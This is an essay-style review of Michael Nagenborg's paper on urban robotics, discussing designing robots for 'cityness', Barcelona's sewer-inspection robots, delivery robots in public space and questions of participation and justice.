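# Michael Nagenborg on urban robotics and responsible urban innovation

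## The paper's question and its two perspectives

*Urban robotics and responsible urban innovation* (2020) is a paper by Michael Nagenborg, a philosopher of technology at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, about how different kinds of robots might fit into cities. It appeared online in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in January 2018 and in print in December 2020, so later writers cite it under either year. Nagenborg begins by observing that robots are leaving factories and entering urban spaces, and he separates two tasks. Engineers and operators have to design and run robots in a way that respects what is good about city life, and cities have to work out whether robots can help with specifically urban problems.

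Nagenborg worked on the ethics of information technology before turning to robots. He wrote his doctorate on privacy and belonged to a research centre for security ethics in Tübingen from 2007 to 2013, according to *Michael Nagenborg*, a profile by 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities. He also co-directed the international Philosophy of the City research group from 2017 to 2024, according to his University of Twente page.

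### From a care robot to a conference talk

The idea goes back to ETHICBOTS, a European project of 2005 to 2008 on the ethics of integrating people and machines. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, it covered the integration of people with software agents, with robots that inhabit human environments, and with devices inside their bodies. Nagenborg worked on regulation for the project. He and the information ethicist Rafael Capurro also edited *Ethics and Robotics* (2009), a volume that grew out of it. The book has chapters on health care, war and emotional machines, but no chapter title mentions a city.

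Nagenborg came to think about cities through a robot made for the home. In a blog post, *Urban Robotics* (2016), he recalls a care robot meant to let elderly people live more independently at home. Its makers marketed it as a mobility aid, but it ran on wheels and could not manage stairs. The example is simple, as he says, but the fault is unusual because it lies in the fit between the robot and the building. An owner who liked the robot and understood its controls perfectly would still have had to leave it at the foot of the stairs.

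In such a case, either the engineers have to give the robot legs or the builders have to put in a ramp. Nagenborg's blunt version of the question, as it came up in the project, was "Should we build cities for robots or humans?" The question is harder than it sounds, because a ramp also helps a person in a wheelchair. In other cases, what helps people can hinder robots. Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves (2025), in *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, draw on several years of fieldwork with delivery robots and self-driving shuttle buses. They report that uneven surfaces, which planners sometimes lay on purpose to make a place more accessible to people, can slow a robot down or trigger its emergency brake.

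Nagenborg's interest revived when he learned that the company MX3D planned to print a steel bridge in Amsterdam with industrial robots. In October 2016 he gave a talk on the subject at the Robophilosophy conference in Aarhus, Denmark. The abstract, *Urban Robotics and Responsible Urban Innovation* (2016), has the same title as the later paper. It covers self-driving cars and the traffic lights that might communicate with them, street lanes reserved for robots, machines for construction and maintenance, and police drones. He wrote that all of these lead to the same choice, whether we want cities designed for robots or robots designed for cities. He argued for the second option, and for taking up the question at once, while the technology was still at an early stage.

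The word "for" in that slogan has two meanings. A robot "for cities" may be one that copes well with city streets or one that does something a city needs done. The paper distinguishes between these meanings, but the talk's abstract doesn't.

Nagenborg's paper appeared in a special issue on responsible robotics. The editors, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Noel Sharkey, are co-founders of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which had helped to organise the Aarhus workshop where Nagenborg spoke. Their editorial, *Special issue on Responsible Robotics* (2020), defines the field as "the responsible design, development, use, implementation, and regulation of robotics in society". They chose "robotics" over "robot" because they mean the whole practice, including its effects on inequality, waste and urban planning. They also insist that responsibility always rests with people and never with a machine.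 They describe Nagenborg's paper as a discussion of robots in urban spaces and how to design them to uphold societal values. That summary captures one of his two tasks well but leaves out the question of whether a city has any use for the robots.

### What counts as an urban robot

For Nagenborg, an urban robot is a robot that people use in a city. He uses the word "robot" broadly. Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues (2008), in *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, defined robots as complex machines that sense and move and that extend the human capability to act. Under this definition, a robot can be any size or shape and need not travel through the street. In the blog post, Nagenborg counts self-driving cars as "robots, by my standards", acknowledging that other people's standards differ.

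*Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design* covers only autonomous, mobile, ground-based robots that people meet exclusively in public places, and deliberately leaves out drones. *Integrating sustainability in the design process of urban service robots* adopts a wider definition from an industrial norm, which defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with some autonomy that moves itself, handles objects or positions them. The norm divides robots into industrial, service and medical ones.

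Nagenborg's broad scope lets him consider effects that are not limited to one type of machine. His example is urban sprawl. Self-driving cars might contribute to it, presumably because a long commute is less of a burden when nobody has to drive. A researcher who looked only at machines on the pavement would miss both this effect and the robot that prints a bridge.

The drawback is that little is true of all urban robots. In *Make Room for Robots* (2026), an essay in the journal *Issues in Science and Technology*, Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews point out that it would be hard to cover forklifts, bicycles and lorries with a single "vehicle policy", and they expect the same difficulty with robots. The boundary of the category is unclear too. Moe and Andrews note that automated heating and lighting systems also sense, decide and act, and IEEE.tv's *Anticipating Urban Robotics*, a lecture for engineers,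 describes buildings as robots with people inside them. Here urban robotics overlaps with the smart city, a city that its managers run with the help of sensors, data and automation. The care robot is another odd case, because it counts as urban if its owner lives in a city, even though its connection to the city is then little more than its location.

Nagenborg's broad category of urban robots is defensible because he wants to know what a city may ask of any such machine. But anyone applying a conclusion about urban robots has to check it for each kind, because a rule that suits a delivery robot may make no sense for a drone.

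### Responsible innovation and value sensitive design

Nagenborg works with ideas from two established approaches. One is responsible research and innovation (RRI), a policy approach under which innovators involve the people whom a technology will affect and consider social needs and effects early, while the design can still change. The European Union built RRI into its research programme Horizon 2020 under the headings of ethics, governance, open access, science education, public engagement and gender equality. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* follows the policy scholar René von Schomberg in describing RRI's aim as research and innovation that are acceptable, socially desirable and sustainable. A British research council has turned the approach into four activities: anticipation, reflection, engagement and action. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, which applies RRI to accidents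 with social robots, says that society in principle takes part in every phase of the work through its stakeholders.

"Acceptable" and "desirable" are different standards, and the difference matters here. Residents may tolerate a robot that they have no particular reason to want.

Value sensitive design is a method for identifying the values at stake in a technology and building them into its design. A team applying it to a delivery robot might choose safety and privacy, then set a top speed and limit how long the operator keeps camera footage. In *Adapting to changing values*, a study of smart-city projects in Rotterdam, Heezen, Pesch and colleagues (2023) use a form of RRI that extends this method from the technology itself to the institutions around it. They do so because city officials mostly assemble existing technologies. Officials cannot redesign a robot they buy, but they can put conditions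 in the contract.

The Rotterdam study also shows how easily officials overlook the question of need. Heezen and colleagues drew on 17 interviews, mostly with municipal staff, and looked for values that smart-city projects might compromise. They did not look for the values the projects were meant to serve, because they expected those goals to be clear already and found that decision-makers tend to treat other values as conditions to respect. Nagenborg would dispute that the goals are clear. As Heezen and colleagues read him, he objects that people present urban technologies as instrumental solutions to practical problems and ignore the specific character and needs of cities.

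Developers follow neither approach by default. *Responsible innovation bottom-up* (2025), a case study of mobile robots in retail, found that values played a limited role in the design goals of developers and early adopters.

### The two perspectives

The perspective that Nagenborg calls responsible urban robotics starts with an existing or planned robot that will be used in a city. The designer then has to ask which issues arise because the place is a city and not a warehouse or a farm. A list of general values cannot answer this question, since a value like safety matters in a warehouse too. Nagenborg therefore holds that the designer needs a substantive account of what city life itself makes important. He calls the desirable qualities that such an account would describe "cityness".

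In responsible urban innovation, people identify a challenge specific to cities and find out what those concerned need before considering whether a robot would help. A project can therefore end without one. Urenio Watch (2018), a site on digital cities, reported in a notice soon after the paper came out that robots may not be the answer to the needs of cities.

A robot can pass one of these tests without passing the other. In 2023 the New York police tried out security robots on subway platforms. According to Moe and Andrews, people could not understand why the robots were preferable to security cameras, or what would happen to the data. The complaint about data concerns the responsible use of a robot already in place. The complaint about cameras concerns whether to use a robot at all, so improving the robot's behavior would not have answered it.

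Delivery robots illustrate the two lines of questioning. Under responsible urban robotics, the designer asks how a robot should behave among pedestrians. Draft international standards partly answer this by recommending that the robot stand aside and keep a "shy distance" from people. But in Chicago, where two companies began testing food delivery robots, one pedestrian said of a robot approaching with its headlights on that "we instinctively got out of its way". By mid-April 2026 more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the programme. Over a quarter of them had also filed incident reports, which included collisions, injuries and robots blocking wheelchairs and pushchairs. The signatories are not a representative sample of pedestrians, so these figures do not give a rate of harm, but the reports do show what kinds of problems a designer has to plan for.

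Changing how a robot is used can solve a problem, as can improving its software. Pelikan and colleagues describe self-driving shuttle buses that kept blocking the road near a school while parents were dropping off their children. The operators moved the start of the service to after the morning rush. Nagenborg's phrase "design and use" covers this kind of change as well as changes to the technology.

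Under responsible urban innovation, the same delivery robot is judged instead by which needs it meets, and whose. Moe and Andrews suggest that robots might serve elderly people who cannot leave home, or cut congestion and emissions from deliveries. A city could check each claim by comparing robots with other ways of doing the same job, such as bicycle couriers. The needs a robot meets can also change without any change to the robot. *Humans, robots and artificial intelligences reconfiguring urban life in a crisis* (2023) examines Milton Keynes in England, where companies introduced robots in 2018 to automate on-demand grocery delivery. Two years later, the pandemic disrupted routines across the town and changed the value of delivery without a human courier.

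The two examinations are distinct, but the result of one affects the other. Pelikan and colleagues suggest that if robots contribute substantially to public services, guidance for residents on how to live with them may become a necessary trade-off. It also seems to follow that people have little reason to be patient with a robot that meets no public need, and that its designers should expect people to hold it to a stricter standard of conduct.

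A study of one person with one robot also cannot answer either question, because most of the people who encounter a delivery robot are not its users. They did not order anything, and nobody asked for their consent. Research on human-robot interaction long concentrated on users, but it has been moving towards bystanders and places. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), a study of robotic rubbish bins, takes up the roboticist Pericle Salvini's proposal that researchers should look for unintended interactions between robots and passers-by. *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026) describes delivery robots as part of street life, including its work zones and daily routines. The contrast between an ethics of the city and an ethics of the single encounter is therefore less sharp than it was when Nagenborg wrote.

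Some effects, though, appear only when many machines act at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treated the dark traffic signals as four-way stops, as the rules require, but sent remote staff more requests for confirmation than they could handle. Waymo later disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages, and workers had to retrieve 64 cars by hand. A test of one passenger in one car would have found nothing wrong, because each car acted cautiously and legally, but together the cars blocked intersections and hindered emergency services.

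A single encounter with a robot tells us even less about whether the city needs it. A customer who likes the delivery robot and gets her groceries on time gives the company some information about its service. But whether the city needs the service also depends on the neighbours who order nothing and on other possible uses of the pavement.

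## Designing robots for the qualities of city life

In his first perspective, responsible urban robotics, Nagenborg argues that anyone who puts a robot in a city puts it among people who already have their own ways of treating one another. Responsible design therefore has to start from what is good about city life, so designers should, in his phrase, "design for cityness".

The premise about existing norms is easy to accept. Pelikan and colleagues photographed a window cleaner kicking a delivery robot that had slowed down while passing him. A safety engineer would want a robot to slow down near people in a warehouse, but on the street this kept the robot in the man's workspace for longer.

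The norms of a place can be bad. The same researchers mention spikes on benches, which keep homeless people from sleeping there. A robot that fitted in perfectly with a street like that would be conforming to something cruel. Describing local custom is therefore not enough for Nagenborg's purpose.

"Design for" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a robot should leave the good qualities of a place intact, or that it should add to them. A delivery company might leave them intact just by keeping its robots out of people's way. Pelikan and colleagues take Nagenborg's question in the more ambitious sense, as asking how robots could "foster desirable qualities of life in the city". Success in this sense is much harder to show, because a robot can avoid bothering anyone without improving anything.

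### Where the idea of cityness comes from

The word "cityness" comes from Saskia Sassen, a sociologist best known for her work on global cities. She preferred it to "urbanity", which she thought too closely tied to Western cities and their idea of public space. For Sassen, cityness arises where different people and activities meet and produce something new. She also describes cities as complex but incomplete systems. That incompleteness lets people without power make a history and a culture there, and lets cities outlive corporations that are far more powerful and tightly organised.

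In Sassen's description, what comes of a meeting need not be good. Nagenborg adopts her term but uses it only for the desirable qualities of city life, which turns it from a description into a standard. The term itself does not specify which qualities are desirable.

Among the works Nagenborg cites, *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, gives the fullest account of the qualities of city life. Young defines city life as "the being together of strangers" and contrasts it with the ideal of community, in which people know and understand one another face to face. She distrusts that ideal because a group that prizes mutual understanding tends to shut out people who are hard to understand. In a city, people can share streets and institutions without becoming alike or even knowing one another.

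Young names four virtues of city life. The first is that groups can differ without excluding one another. The second is that streets and districts have a variety of uses, which draws people out. The third is what she calls eroticism, in the wide sense of pleasure in meeting what is strange or surprising. The fourth is publicity, meaning that anyone may enter a public space, speak and be heard there. Young knew that actual cities are segregated and unjust, and she offered these virtues as an ideal for criticising them.

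Strangers who mix freely in streets and parks may not develop a culture of civility. *Animated Space*, an essay in the journal *Public Culture*, counts the belief that they do among the "ambitious expectations" that have long surrounded public space. This doubt weakens a designer's promise that a robot will make a neighbourhood friendlier. It is less of a problem for Young, who does not ask strangers to become friendly. Her ideal is partly met when two people who would dislike each other's company can both use the same square.

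### What the standard would change in a robot

Much advice on responsible robots starts instead from users and compliance. In *Responsible Service Robots*, for example, Van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues (2025) stress that designers should include users' perspectives to comply with ethical and legal standards. Designing for cityness would require attention to people who are not users, and to conduct that no law forbids.

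Pelikan and colleagues observed that a delivery robot can often keep a steady speed, which looks like good design to its operator, because passers-by step off the pavement or swerve on their bicycles. They also write that designers of public robots largely ignore street life and treat people as obstacles to navigate around. A designer working for cityness would count how often pedestrians gave way, as well as collisions and delays. Two people chatting in the middle of the path would be using the street properly, and the robot would have to go round them or be late. It could not always stop and wait, because a stationary robot also takes up space on the pavement.

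Strangers can be at ease in a square partly because nobody there keeps a record of them, and a robot that records could change that. In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, the study of robotic rubbish bins in New York, 14 people raised privacy concerns about the robots' cameras, and one called them "a little surveillance-y". The researchers suggest icons on the robot to show what happens to the footage, much as the recycling symbol shows what happens to waste. A designer could go further and have the robot steer by its camera without storing anything, but then anyone it knocked over would have no recording to rely on. A short recording that the robot overwrites unless it hits something would ease but not remove the conflict between anonymity and accountability.

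The standard matters most where operators use robots to move people on. Robots in Singapore have patrolled for badly parked bicycles and people smoking in prohibited places, and they caused public unease. On Young's account, a robot that tells a rough sleeper to leave a square damages the openness to everyone that makes the square public. But a man who harasses women there also drives people out. Keeping the square open to everyone and keeping everyone safe can therefore require opposite behavior from the same robot, and "design for cityness" includes no rule for choosing between them. A reasonable response is to leave such decisions to a human officer who can talk to the people concerned. This limits what the robot may do, but the officer still has to choose between openness and safety.

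### Stone's objection and his six principles

Stone (2021), in *Design for values and the city*, raises a general version of this difficulty. He takes up an old complaint that much of the literature on value sensitive design never explains what values are, or which of them matter in which circumstances and why. If designers begin with a vague idea of safety, the error carries through to the product. Some critics want the method to adopt a definite ethical theory. Stone replies that this may only "pass the buck", because someone would then have to justify the theory.

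He criticizes the method and draws on Nagenborg for support. He adopts Nagenborg's view that "urban technology" is a way of looking at how a technology and the city depend on each other. Nagenborg's example is the lift, without which people could not live in skyscrapers. But the objection also applies to cityness. Although "desirable qualities of city life" is more specific than "values", a designer still has to ask which qualities are meant and who finds them desirable.

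Stone's repair consists of six principles, which he illustrates with street lighting:

- Study a particular technology, and avoid abstract categories such as "smart". His subject is urban lighting, of which smart lamps are only the latest version.
- Look beyond its boundaries. Self-driving cars may need less light than human drivers, so their arrival could make dark motorways possible and reduce light pollution.
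- Look at its history. Lamp posts with cameras seem to raise a new problem, but people have fought over street lights as instruments of public order since at least the French Revolution, when rebels smashed lanterns.
- Take its symbolism seriously. People feel safer in bright light, although the evidence that it makes them safer is contentious and strong contrast can make it harder to see.
- Ask what is valuable in a given time and place before trying to define values. Stone's own answer for cities at night is darkness. He does not claim that darkness is good in itself, only that cities with too much light would gain from having some back.
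- Give up on completeness, because what residents find valuable will change.

The fifth principle is the most useful for Nagenborg. Room to stop and talk could be a quality to design for on the pavement, as darkness is at night. Engineers can work with something this concrete, and residents can disagree with it, more easily than with a word like "cityness". The principle about symbolism is useful for patrol robots, since a machine with flashing lights may reassure people without preventing any crime.

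Even so, the principles are better at finding values than at choosing between them. Stone concedes much of this when he calls them heuristics, notes that he derived them from work on a single technology, and says that designers still have to consult the people affected. He also uses "cityness" more broadly than Nagenborg does. Stone writes of "the process of cityness", the continual making and remaking of a city, which every urban technology affects, so a network of surveillance cameras contributes to it as surely as a park bench does. A designer can be for or against cityness only in Nagenborg's narrower sense.

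### A bridge that registers its users

Nagenborg has also tried to approach cityness through data. He co-led BRIDE ("Bridging Data in the Built Environment"), a research project on the steel bridge that robots printed for Amsterdam. Sensors on the bridge register strain and vibration as people cross, so the project's researchers saw it as a place to study city life as well as a structure to monitor.

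The choice of a bridge suits his broad view of urban robotics, because a bridge made by robots can affect how people linger or pass one another long after the robots have gone. The bridge also shows how hard cityness is to measure. Sensors can use the vibrations from footsteps to indicate when it is busy, but they cannot distinguish two strangers sharing the railing from two friends, or reveal who avoids the bridge because it has sensors. Cameras and microphones would pick up more, but past a certain point they would reduce cityness itself, because they take away the anonymity that lets strangers be at ease.

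### What passers-by do when they meet a robot

Field researchers have studied this more directly, by putting robots in public places and watching. In the autumn of 2022, the New York team sent two rubbish bins on wheels, one for recycling and one for general waste, around Astor Place in Manhattan. Hidden operators steered them by remote control. The researchers identified 274 interactions in ten hours and interviewed 65 individuals or groups. They put up no sign explaining what the bins were for, because they wanted to see how people would work it out.

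People wanted to know who had put the robot bins there and why, and the answer they settled on affected how they behaved. They discussed whether the bins would make New Yorkers lazy, cost jobs or get in the way of wheelchairs. This is good evidence for Nagenborg's premise that a robot in a city enters a setting that already has norms. It also suggests that a designer cannot satisfy those norms through the robot's movements alone, because passers-by cannot tell who owns a robot from how politely it drives.

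The bins also led strangers to interact with one another. A woman who had used one before showed a puzzled girl how it worked by talking to the bin and throwing her rubbish in, without addressing the girl. Another time, a man followed one of the robots, pointing at it and asking passers-by who was responsible. When one passer-by said "I love them", he pulled the robot to the ground. The researchers assume that he took it for a surveillance device, though the noise of its motor drowned out most of his words.

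*Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* comes closer to testing the ambitious reading, because its designers set out to improve a place. They put three benches, two of which could move, in the arcade of a university library, near a sculpture that most visitors walked past. When visitors came by, a hidden operator sent one bench rolling slowly towards the others, and the outer two then turned inwards to form an arc facing the sculpture. The team ran 98 of these trials over 26 hours. In 14 trials nobody noticed, in 51 trials people noticed but did not sit, and in 33 trials somebody sat down.

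Twenty times, people who had noticed the benches went on to discover the sculpture or its plaque. In five cases, strangers exchanged a smile or a few words about what was happening. Visitors also used the benches in ways the designers had not planned. Four sat on a bench while it was moving, and others lifted their feet in the hope of a ride. This kind of play fits Sassen's idea of the incomplete city and the pleasure that Young describes in city life.

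But one man had sat down on the fixed bench to rest. The other two benches rolled towards him, a crowd looked on, and two children ran over screaming and climbed aboard. He told the researchers that he found it "bothering" and was a little afraid of attracting too many strangers. Some people had already objected to being prompted in an earlier trial with 35 participants, in which a bench wiggled to get them talking to a researcher posing as a stranger. Conversation followed in 31 cases, but seven participants thought the prompting unnecessary or unnatural, and one asked, "Why does the bench want to tell me what to do?"

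The trial was a success if the measure is conversation between strangers. Its success is more doubtful by Young's standard, because being together as strangers includes the freedom to ignore one another. Before building anything, the team had seen people use this freedom in parks and city centres, where they shared a bench in silence for long periods until something like a crying baby got them talking.

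These studies mostly measure reactions to a robot. The bench team did not compare its results with days when the benches stayed still, so we cannot tell whether five exchanges between strangers was more than usual for the arcade. Of the team's 55 interviews, 54 were with groups, which leaves out nearly everyone who came alone and might have wanted quiet. The New York researchers acknowledge that people who disliked the bins tended to leave or refuse an interview, and that most participants were meeting the bins for the first time. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) reports that the bins went out again in 2023, bringing the total to 20 hours on plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn, which is still too short for the novelty to wear off.

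Pelikan and colleagues offer a better idea of what to look for. They build on the work of William H. Whyte, who filmed how people used New York's plazas, and propose that designers consider four characteristics of a public place: its local identity, its physical environment, its activities, and how people relate to one another and to the robot. They also name conditions that make a street lively, such as public seating, independent businesses and a mix of uses in each block. Their framework guides observation but sets no threshold a robot must pass. Much of what they found under local identity, such as Swedish nicknames on shuttle buses or a campus mascot on a delivery robot, makes a machine look like it belongs but doesn't improve the place.

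To find out whether a robot contributes to cityness, researchers would have to study the same square over months, with and without the robot, and learn who had stopped coming as well as who stayed to watch. The results might well support leaving the robot out. Pelikan and colleagues acknowledge that their four characteristics can also serve as arguments for keeping robots away, for instance during large events, when current robots are "simply clumsy and obstructive".

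## Using robots to meet a city's needs

Nagenborg's second perspective, responsible urban innovation, starts with the city's problem rather than with a robot. A team that has already chosen a robot will tend to look for problems that suit it. If the team consults people only after making that choice, they can comment on the robot's speed, but it is too late for them to say they would rather have a caretaker. A team is free to decide against a robot only if it can do so without losing its funding.

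Nagenborg also has doubts about the smart city. The University of Twente's project page, *Responsible Smart City Design*, reports two common criticisms: "smart" is a loaded word, since somebody has to decide what counts as smart, and officials, scientists and engineers support the idea more than residents do. These criticisms are a good reason to check where a project got its list of needs. They don't show that smart-city technology is useless, since a sensor that finds a leaking pipe saves water no matter who wanted it.

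### Robots for Barcelona's sewers

ECHORD++, a robotics programme funded by the European Union, aimed to start from cities' needs. *Public end-users Driven Technological Innovation* (Sanfeliu, Puig-Pey et al., 2018) describes a procedure in which public bodies state a need before any developer applies for funding. From October 2013, the team asked European city councils about their problems and reviewed documentation from the Smart City World Congress. They then paired each problem with one or more robots and sent out the list as a questionnaire. Under energy, for instance, councils could rate their interest in robots that clean solar panels. Councils could add their own problems, but the form also had a space to name a robot for each one.

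Robots were therefore part of the answer from the first questionnaire onward. The team described acquainting city departments with robotics as "an essential task". Few councils replied, so the researchers approached them again in person and by phone, and invited a Japanese roboticist to speak at a workshop. Ten councils eventually proposed 14 challenges, four of them from Barcelona. The 14 included guiding people with limited mobility through pedestrian areas, monitoring air pollution and providing security at crowded events.

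Experts scored the proposals on social impact and innovation (25% each), the city's involvement (20%), and environmental and economic impact (15% each). A panel then chose Barcelona's proposal to mechanise sewer inspection.

Barcelona had 1,532 kilometres of sewers, and about half were high enough for workers to walk through. Inspectors walked through them, in some stretches four times a year, to see where sediment needed clearing. The floors were slippery, and the air could contain toxic hydrogen sulphide. Crews first had to open all the manhole covers along a stretch to ventilate it, so they inspected sewers under busy roads at night. Some other Spanish towns lacked the specialised staff and sometimes left their walkable sewers uninspected, so a robot there would do work that nobody was doing.

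Four robotics researchers and four council staff involved in the service then held eight rounds of discussion to write the specification. They described what the machine should do, such as sending live video and measuring gases, but left its form open. They excluded pipes less than 0.8 metres across because existing equipment could inspect them. For the larger sewers, the city wanted a complete inspection service for under €0.50 a metre, compared with about €0.75 at the time.

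Ten consortia answered the open call, according to Grau, Bolea and colleagues (2017), in *Sustainable technology results for sewage networks in smart cities*. Scientific and technological excellence counted for 60% of the score and economic impact for 20%. Reducing risks to workers was among the main aims, but it had no separate weight in the score. Three consortia reached the design phase, and two of them built prototypes after tests in July 2016, according to the ECHORD++ website.

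One of the two was SIAR, a ground robot from the Portuguese company IDMind and two universities in Seville. The other was ARSI, a four-rotor drone that flies down the middle of the sewer, clear of the waste on the floor. The research centre Eurecat led its development, with partners including FCC, which inspects sewers under contract. In 2017 the main challenge was to inspect 640 metres of sewer in less than four hours, according to Pablo de Olavide University's *Datasets of sewer networks with aerial and ground platforms*. The drone team then made changes the evaluators had required and tested the new version in the city's sewers in July 2018 (ECHORD++, 2019).

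Neither robot was an established product when the programme held its final review in March 2019. Alvito (2019), in *Final Review Meeting*, reported that IDMind was talking to potential investors about a spin-off. For the drone team, Serrano (2019), in a presentation also titled *Final Review Meeting*, reported discussions about selling through FCC and a bid for a public contract in Madrid. González (2019), in the team's business plan, *Marketability, technology readiness level and exploitation plan*, still forecast sales of 30 drones that year but rated the aircraft itself as short of a complete system prototype.

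In Bilbao, the contractor ACCIONA also reports a first pilot inspection with drones and robots, covering 11 of the 61 kilometres of sewer it considers suitable. This supports Barcelona's choice of problem, but it doesn't show whether funding the two prototypes was the best way to protect Barcelona's workers.

### Who had a say, and who would gain

Residents had a small say in the choice. In June 2014, 103 people rated the 14 challenges at a science festival in Barcelona. Sewer inspection received 6.44% of their support, slightly less than the 7.1% each challenge would have received in an even split. Safety in pedestrian areas came first with 13.33%, followed by waste management and street cleaning. Sanfeliu and colleagues write that they added the visitors' comments to the evaluation, but the experts made the choice.

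This survey is weak evidence of what the city wanted. The respondents were visitors to a science festival, who are not a cross-section of residents, and they rated proposals from as far away as Helsinki. Most had probably never been inside a sewer, so they could not easily judge how much the work there needed to change.

The workers did know. Feedback from workers at BCASA, the municipal water company, helped the SIAR team revise its robot, according to ECHORD++'s *Robotic Solution Description* (2018), which gave them some influence over the machine. But BCASA's workers were not necessarily the ones who walked the sewers, since FCC had its own inspection brigades. Workers can also advise on a robot's design without having a say in how many people will work alongside it.

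González's plan would shrink each brigade from four workers to two, because nobody would need to go inside. Barcelona had four brigades, so eight jobs were at stake. González's cost comparison weighs the savings on staff against the price of the drone, but leaves out the cost of retraining or redeploying the workers.

His figures also need care. He puts the saving at 43.2%, but the annual costs he lists, €178,001 for a brigade now and €119,032 with the drone, give a saving of about 33%. He expects lower costs to raise FCC's profit margin and to save the city almost €440,000 a year, but any money the city saves cannot also add to FCC's profit. In his pessimistic scenario the drone inspects 1,800 metres a day, fewer than the 2,000 that FCC's brigades already managed.

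A sewer worker might be glad never to go underground again and still object to losing a colleague or his own job. A more modest option was to keep the full brigade, which could send a robot ahead to find the source of toxic gas, a use the specification mentions, before deciding whether to go in. This would have made the work safer but saved less money, and the city had asked for a lower price.

Justice is central to Nagenborg's second perspective, as Urenio Watch noted, and here he draws on the planning scholar Susan Fainstein. In *The Just City* (2010), Fainstein judges urban policy by equity, diversity and democracy, giving priority to equity when they conflict. She doubts that fair discussion is enough to produce fair results, because people with more power tend to do better in discussions and a majority may support an unjust policy. She therefore wants planners to ask who benefits, and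 to favour policies that help people who are badly off.

Fainstein's view can be used to defend the experts in Barcelona, since the danger to a few workers could reasonably outweigh the preferences of 103 festival visitors. But equity also depends on what happens to the eight jobs and who keeps the savings. By her standard, the city may have chosen the right problem but been about to solve it unfairly.

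### The comparison with architecture

Nagenborg turns to architecture, whose practitioners have had to ask whom they serve. Architects have traditionally worked for clients who could afford them, but a movement within the profession wants them to serve the many as well as the "lucky few". Nagenborg's example is the incremental housing of the Chilean architect Alejandro Aravena.

In Iquique, in northern Chile, Aravena's firm Elemental had to rehouse about a hundred families who had lived for decades on an informally occupied site near the city centre. The public subsidy was about $7,500 per family for both land and building. Moving the families to cheaper land on the outskirts would have taken them away from their work and schools. Elemental instead built half of a larger house for each family on the original site, with the structure, kitchen and bathroom in place, and left space for the family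 to fill in as it could afford to. The families took part in the planning.

Like Elemental, roboticists could start with people who could never commission the work themselves. They could also divide the work as Elemental did when it built the parts that are hard for a family to build safely and left the rest to the residents. A manufacturer could supply a robot's motors, brakes and sensors, and let a neighbourhood or a sewer brigade decide what it carries and when it runs.

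The comparison has limits. A company that runs a robot in public can't let residents rebuild it the way a family can add a room to its own house, because the company is answerable for the robot's safety. Elemental also knew which families it was building for, while nobody can list all the people a delivery robot will pass. A sewer robot is closer to Aravena's case, because the workers who will use it, or lose their jobs to it, are a small group the developers can meet.

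A deeper difference is that the families in Iquique plainly needed homes, whereas responsible urban innovation is supposed to find out whether a city needs a robot. Architecture can therefore teach roboticists a lot about whom to serve and how to share decisions, but not whether to build a robot.

### When participation comes too late

Projects often invite people to take part only after someone has settled what the project is for. In *A Methodological Proposal for the Integration of Robotic Services*, Puig-Pey, Amante and colleagues (2025), from the same Catalan research community as the sewer project, set out a method for bringing robots into public space and try it on ONA, a delivery robot. The team first describes the robot and its service, then studies the place, and finally looks for agreement on what to change in each. Users, citizens and public bodies should take part along the way.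 But Puig-Pey and colleagues assume that somebody has already analysed the business and logistics, so the discussion is about how to fit the robot in. They cite Nagenborg in support of a "mixed approach", in which cities adapt their surroundings to robots while protecting the quality of the city, but their three steps do not include his demand to begin with the need.

The Brussels work on service robots has a similar gap. Van der Schoor and colleagues consider robots on "public interest missions" and argue that the ethical and legal difficulties have received too little attention. They review these difficulties, recommend measures for designers and developers, and discuss how feasible the measures are. Their advice is useful once a city has a mission that calls for a robot. It can help a designer make the robot more acceptable to its users, but the designer is in no position to tell the city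 that hiring more street cleaners would have been better.

One could instead hope for responsible innovation from the bottom up, in which the makers of mobile robots raise questions of value themselves. They are well placed to do so because they work on a design while it is still easy to change. But values played only a limited role in the retail case study "Responsible Innovation from the Bottom Up". Makers who earn money by selling robots also have little reason to look hard for cases where a city would do better without one.

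People can describe what is wrong with their work or their street without knowing anything about robots, so they can be asked what they need before a prototype exists. Defenders of late participation can reply that people find it hard to judge a machine that doesn't exist yet. The SIAR team's experience supports this, since the team revised its robot after building and trying earlier versions. This is a good argument for also consulting people about prototypes.

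Opinions can also change after a project has started. Heezen and colleagues built their framework for smart-city decisions around changing values, which implies that one round of consultation is not enough, even if it comes early. A city could write review dates into its contract with a robot operator and keep the right to end the service if residents change their minds about it.

An elected council can fairly claim to speak for its residents, and no city can hold a public debate about every purchase. These are convincing reasons to let the council decide routine purchases itself. They are less convincing in the case of the sewer workers, because the city was also the customer and wanted a cheaper service.

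Consultation does not have to slow developers down. Alvito thought that constant dialogue with BCASA had improved the ground robot, and called close collaboration with end users critical. Serrano valued the detailed account of what the city needed, though he would have liked more freedom in the final phase. In 2013, it would have taken little time to ask the sewer brigades what would make their work safer before showing anyone a list of robots. The brigades might have asked for a robot, or for better ventilation and more staff.

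## Who gives up space to robots, and who decides

Robots on the street need room that people already use, unlike sewer robots, which work where almost nobody else wants to be. In the abstract of his 2016 talk, Nagenborg writes that robots are starting to "co-shape the urban environment". The special traffic lights and reserved lanes he mentions there would affect everybody on the street, including people who never use a robot. Pedestrians would have to cross the robots' lane, and a market trader couldn't put up a stall in it.

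Robots can also take space without any building work. A typical pavement delivery robot is about 60 centimetres wide (Kovacic, Marvin and While, 2023, *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology*). On a two-metre pavement, it takes up nearly a third of the width, and two robots passing each other take up more than half. One robot an hour hardly changes a street, but a steady stream would force people to walk as they do on a path full of bicycles.

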